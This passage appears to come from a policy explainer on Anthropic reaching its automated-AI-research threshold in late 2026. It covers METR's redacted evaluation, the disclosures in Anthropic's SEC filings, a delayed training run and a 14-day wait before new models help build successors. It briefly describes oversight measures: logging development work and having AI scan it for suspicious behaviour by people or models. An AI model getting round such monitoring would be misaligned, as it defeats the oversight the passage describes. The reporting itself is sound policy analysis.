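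Even if the answers were accurate, the company might only have doubled its pace. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of work by people and five of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part shrinks to about three days, but the waiting stays the same. The project then takes about five and a half weeks, so the overall pace has not quite doubled.

METR saw no clear obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next year. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate how much the models have improved.

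Outsiders can check very little of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The danger of speeding up other developers is real, and it is a better reason to redact than commercial sensitivity alone. But it applies to nearly everything worth knowing about the speed of AI research, so the public will have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important facts.

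McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The embedded team formally has better publication rights, but Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so whether the team can publish more in practice will depend on how the company interprets the agreed categories.

### The threshold finding in a stock-market filing

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for automated research, and METR's two November publications were both relevant to whether the company had reached it. In the August risk report, the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version implied 1.97, which is too close to two to show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers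 at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading the METR study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold since then.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
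- On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened to it in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had determined that it had met the threshold.

The day before the last of these, Anthropic had published the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain.

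Both statements can be true because the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The other requires Anthropic to observe or expect company-wide progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and to think the trend likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In the filing, Anthropic said it based its finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

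Counting expectations is sensible. Test scores measure existing models, so a company that waits for the scores to prove an acceleration will learn of it months late. The finding also counts in Anthropic's favour because the company declared the threshold met within four months of making it harder to cross in July.

The drawback is that the public cannot examine Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, when it expected them or how much they would speed up its research. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not pass them on because of Anthropic's redactions.

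The finding appeared in a prospectus, which is an unusual place for it, and two days after the filing Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus but mostly face complaints if they are slow to update a safety page. Securities law may therefore have led Anthropic to disclose the finding sooner than its scaling policy alone would have.

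### What the finding required

Under the policy, once Anthropic reaches this threshold, it aims to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do security research, test its models' alignment, attack its own filters, and describe its progress in risk reports.

Engineers would notice the central records more than any other change, because other people and AI systems could examine their work on a model as they did it. Little of this was new, since the company's public roadmap already included these goals.

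The policy does not call for a pause at this point. Anthropic promised in February to delay in two competitive situations, and neither seems to apply. Amodei has said that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, so Anthropic probably lacks a clear lead. It is also unlikely to have strong evidence that all its rivals' models are safe. On 10 November the company said it was still evaluating what the finding implied.

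### A training run moves to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he announced the delay, rejects stopping AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely.

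Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training the new model. It wanted time to protect the model weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. The summer freezes had followed problems that had already occurred, so this was the first large stoppage that either Anthropic or OpenAI presented as purely preventive.

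Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens, mostly from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. In April it had mainly taken engineers from product teams, which delays new features. Taking them from the teams that train and run models slows model development, and it lets people who know the training systems help secure them.

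Their work includes building restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, replacing outside software with the company's own, and repairing training tasks. Staff must also assess whether a major new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before they use it in training. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Amodei said companies across the industry were using AI to find problems on this scale.

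### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one before anyone has had time to study it. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company has started with less than a quarter of that minimum. Mathur reports that the company may extend its wait later.

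The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October. If, for example, a new model were ready every six weeks, a 14-day wait would leave capability researchers using the previous model a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be one or two models behind.

Much also depends on how staff classify their work. Repairing a faulty training task makes a model safer but may also make it more capable. A researcher who wants to use the new model immediately has a reason to call her project safety research, and press accounts do not say who would check that label. The embedded METR team could check it, since it has access to internal systems and may write about the company's practices.

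### OpenAI, Google and the new shareholders

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement for OpenAI. They wrote that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its own next flagship model, but does not give the length of OpenAI's delay.

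If OpenAI's delay is about as long as Anthropic's, neither company loses ground to the other, just as when both have the same gate. Other developers can still gain on both. Google released Gemini 4 Neon around this time, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's statement limits Google.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry with such short leads. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that did not wait, it would lose nearly half its lead. It would lose at most a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, which he put six to 12 months behind. If METR is right about the pace, developers now make about as much progress in six weeks as they would have made in 12 at the earlier rate. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while the training run is delayed.

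Anthropic has not said how much the delay will cost. Its filing of 10 November shows $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That averages about $8 billion every six weeks. Reuters reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of an earlier total whether or not it uses the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. But most of this capacity can serve customers or run other research during the delay, so the delay should cost far less than $8 billion. The larger cost may be the revenue lost by selling a better model six weeks later.

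Investors who were about to buy Anthropic's shares had some reason to be surprised by the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that the company would bring in evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the business plan it described centered on using AI to build better AI. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own and slightly slowed its use of AI to build better AI.

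Shareholders could not easily have prevented this. Under the proposed terms, Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the board. These terms would protect a decision to wait from investors who want faster growth, but they would also protect a decision to start in January with the new safeguards unfinished. The press reports do not say whether anyone outside the company must agree that the safeguards are ready.
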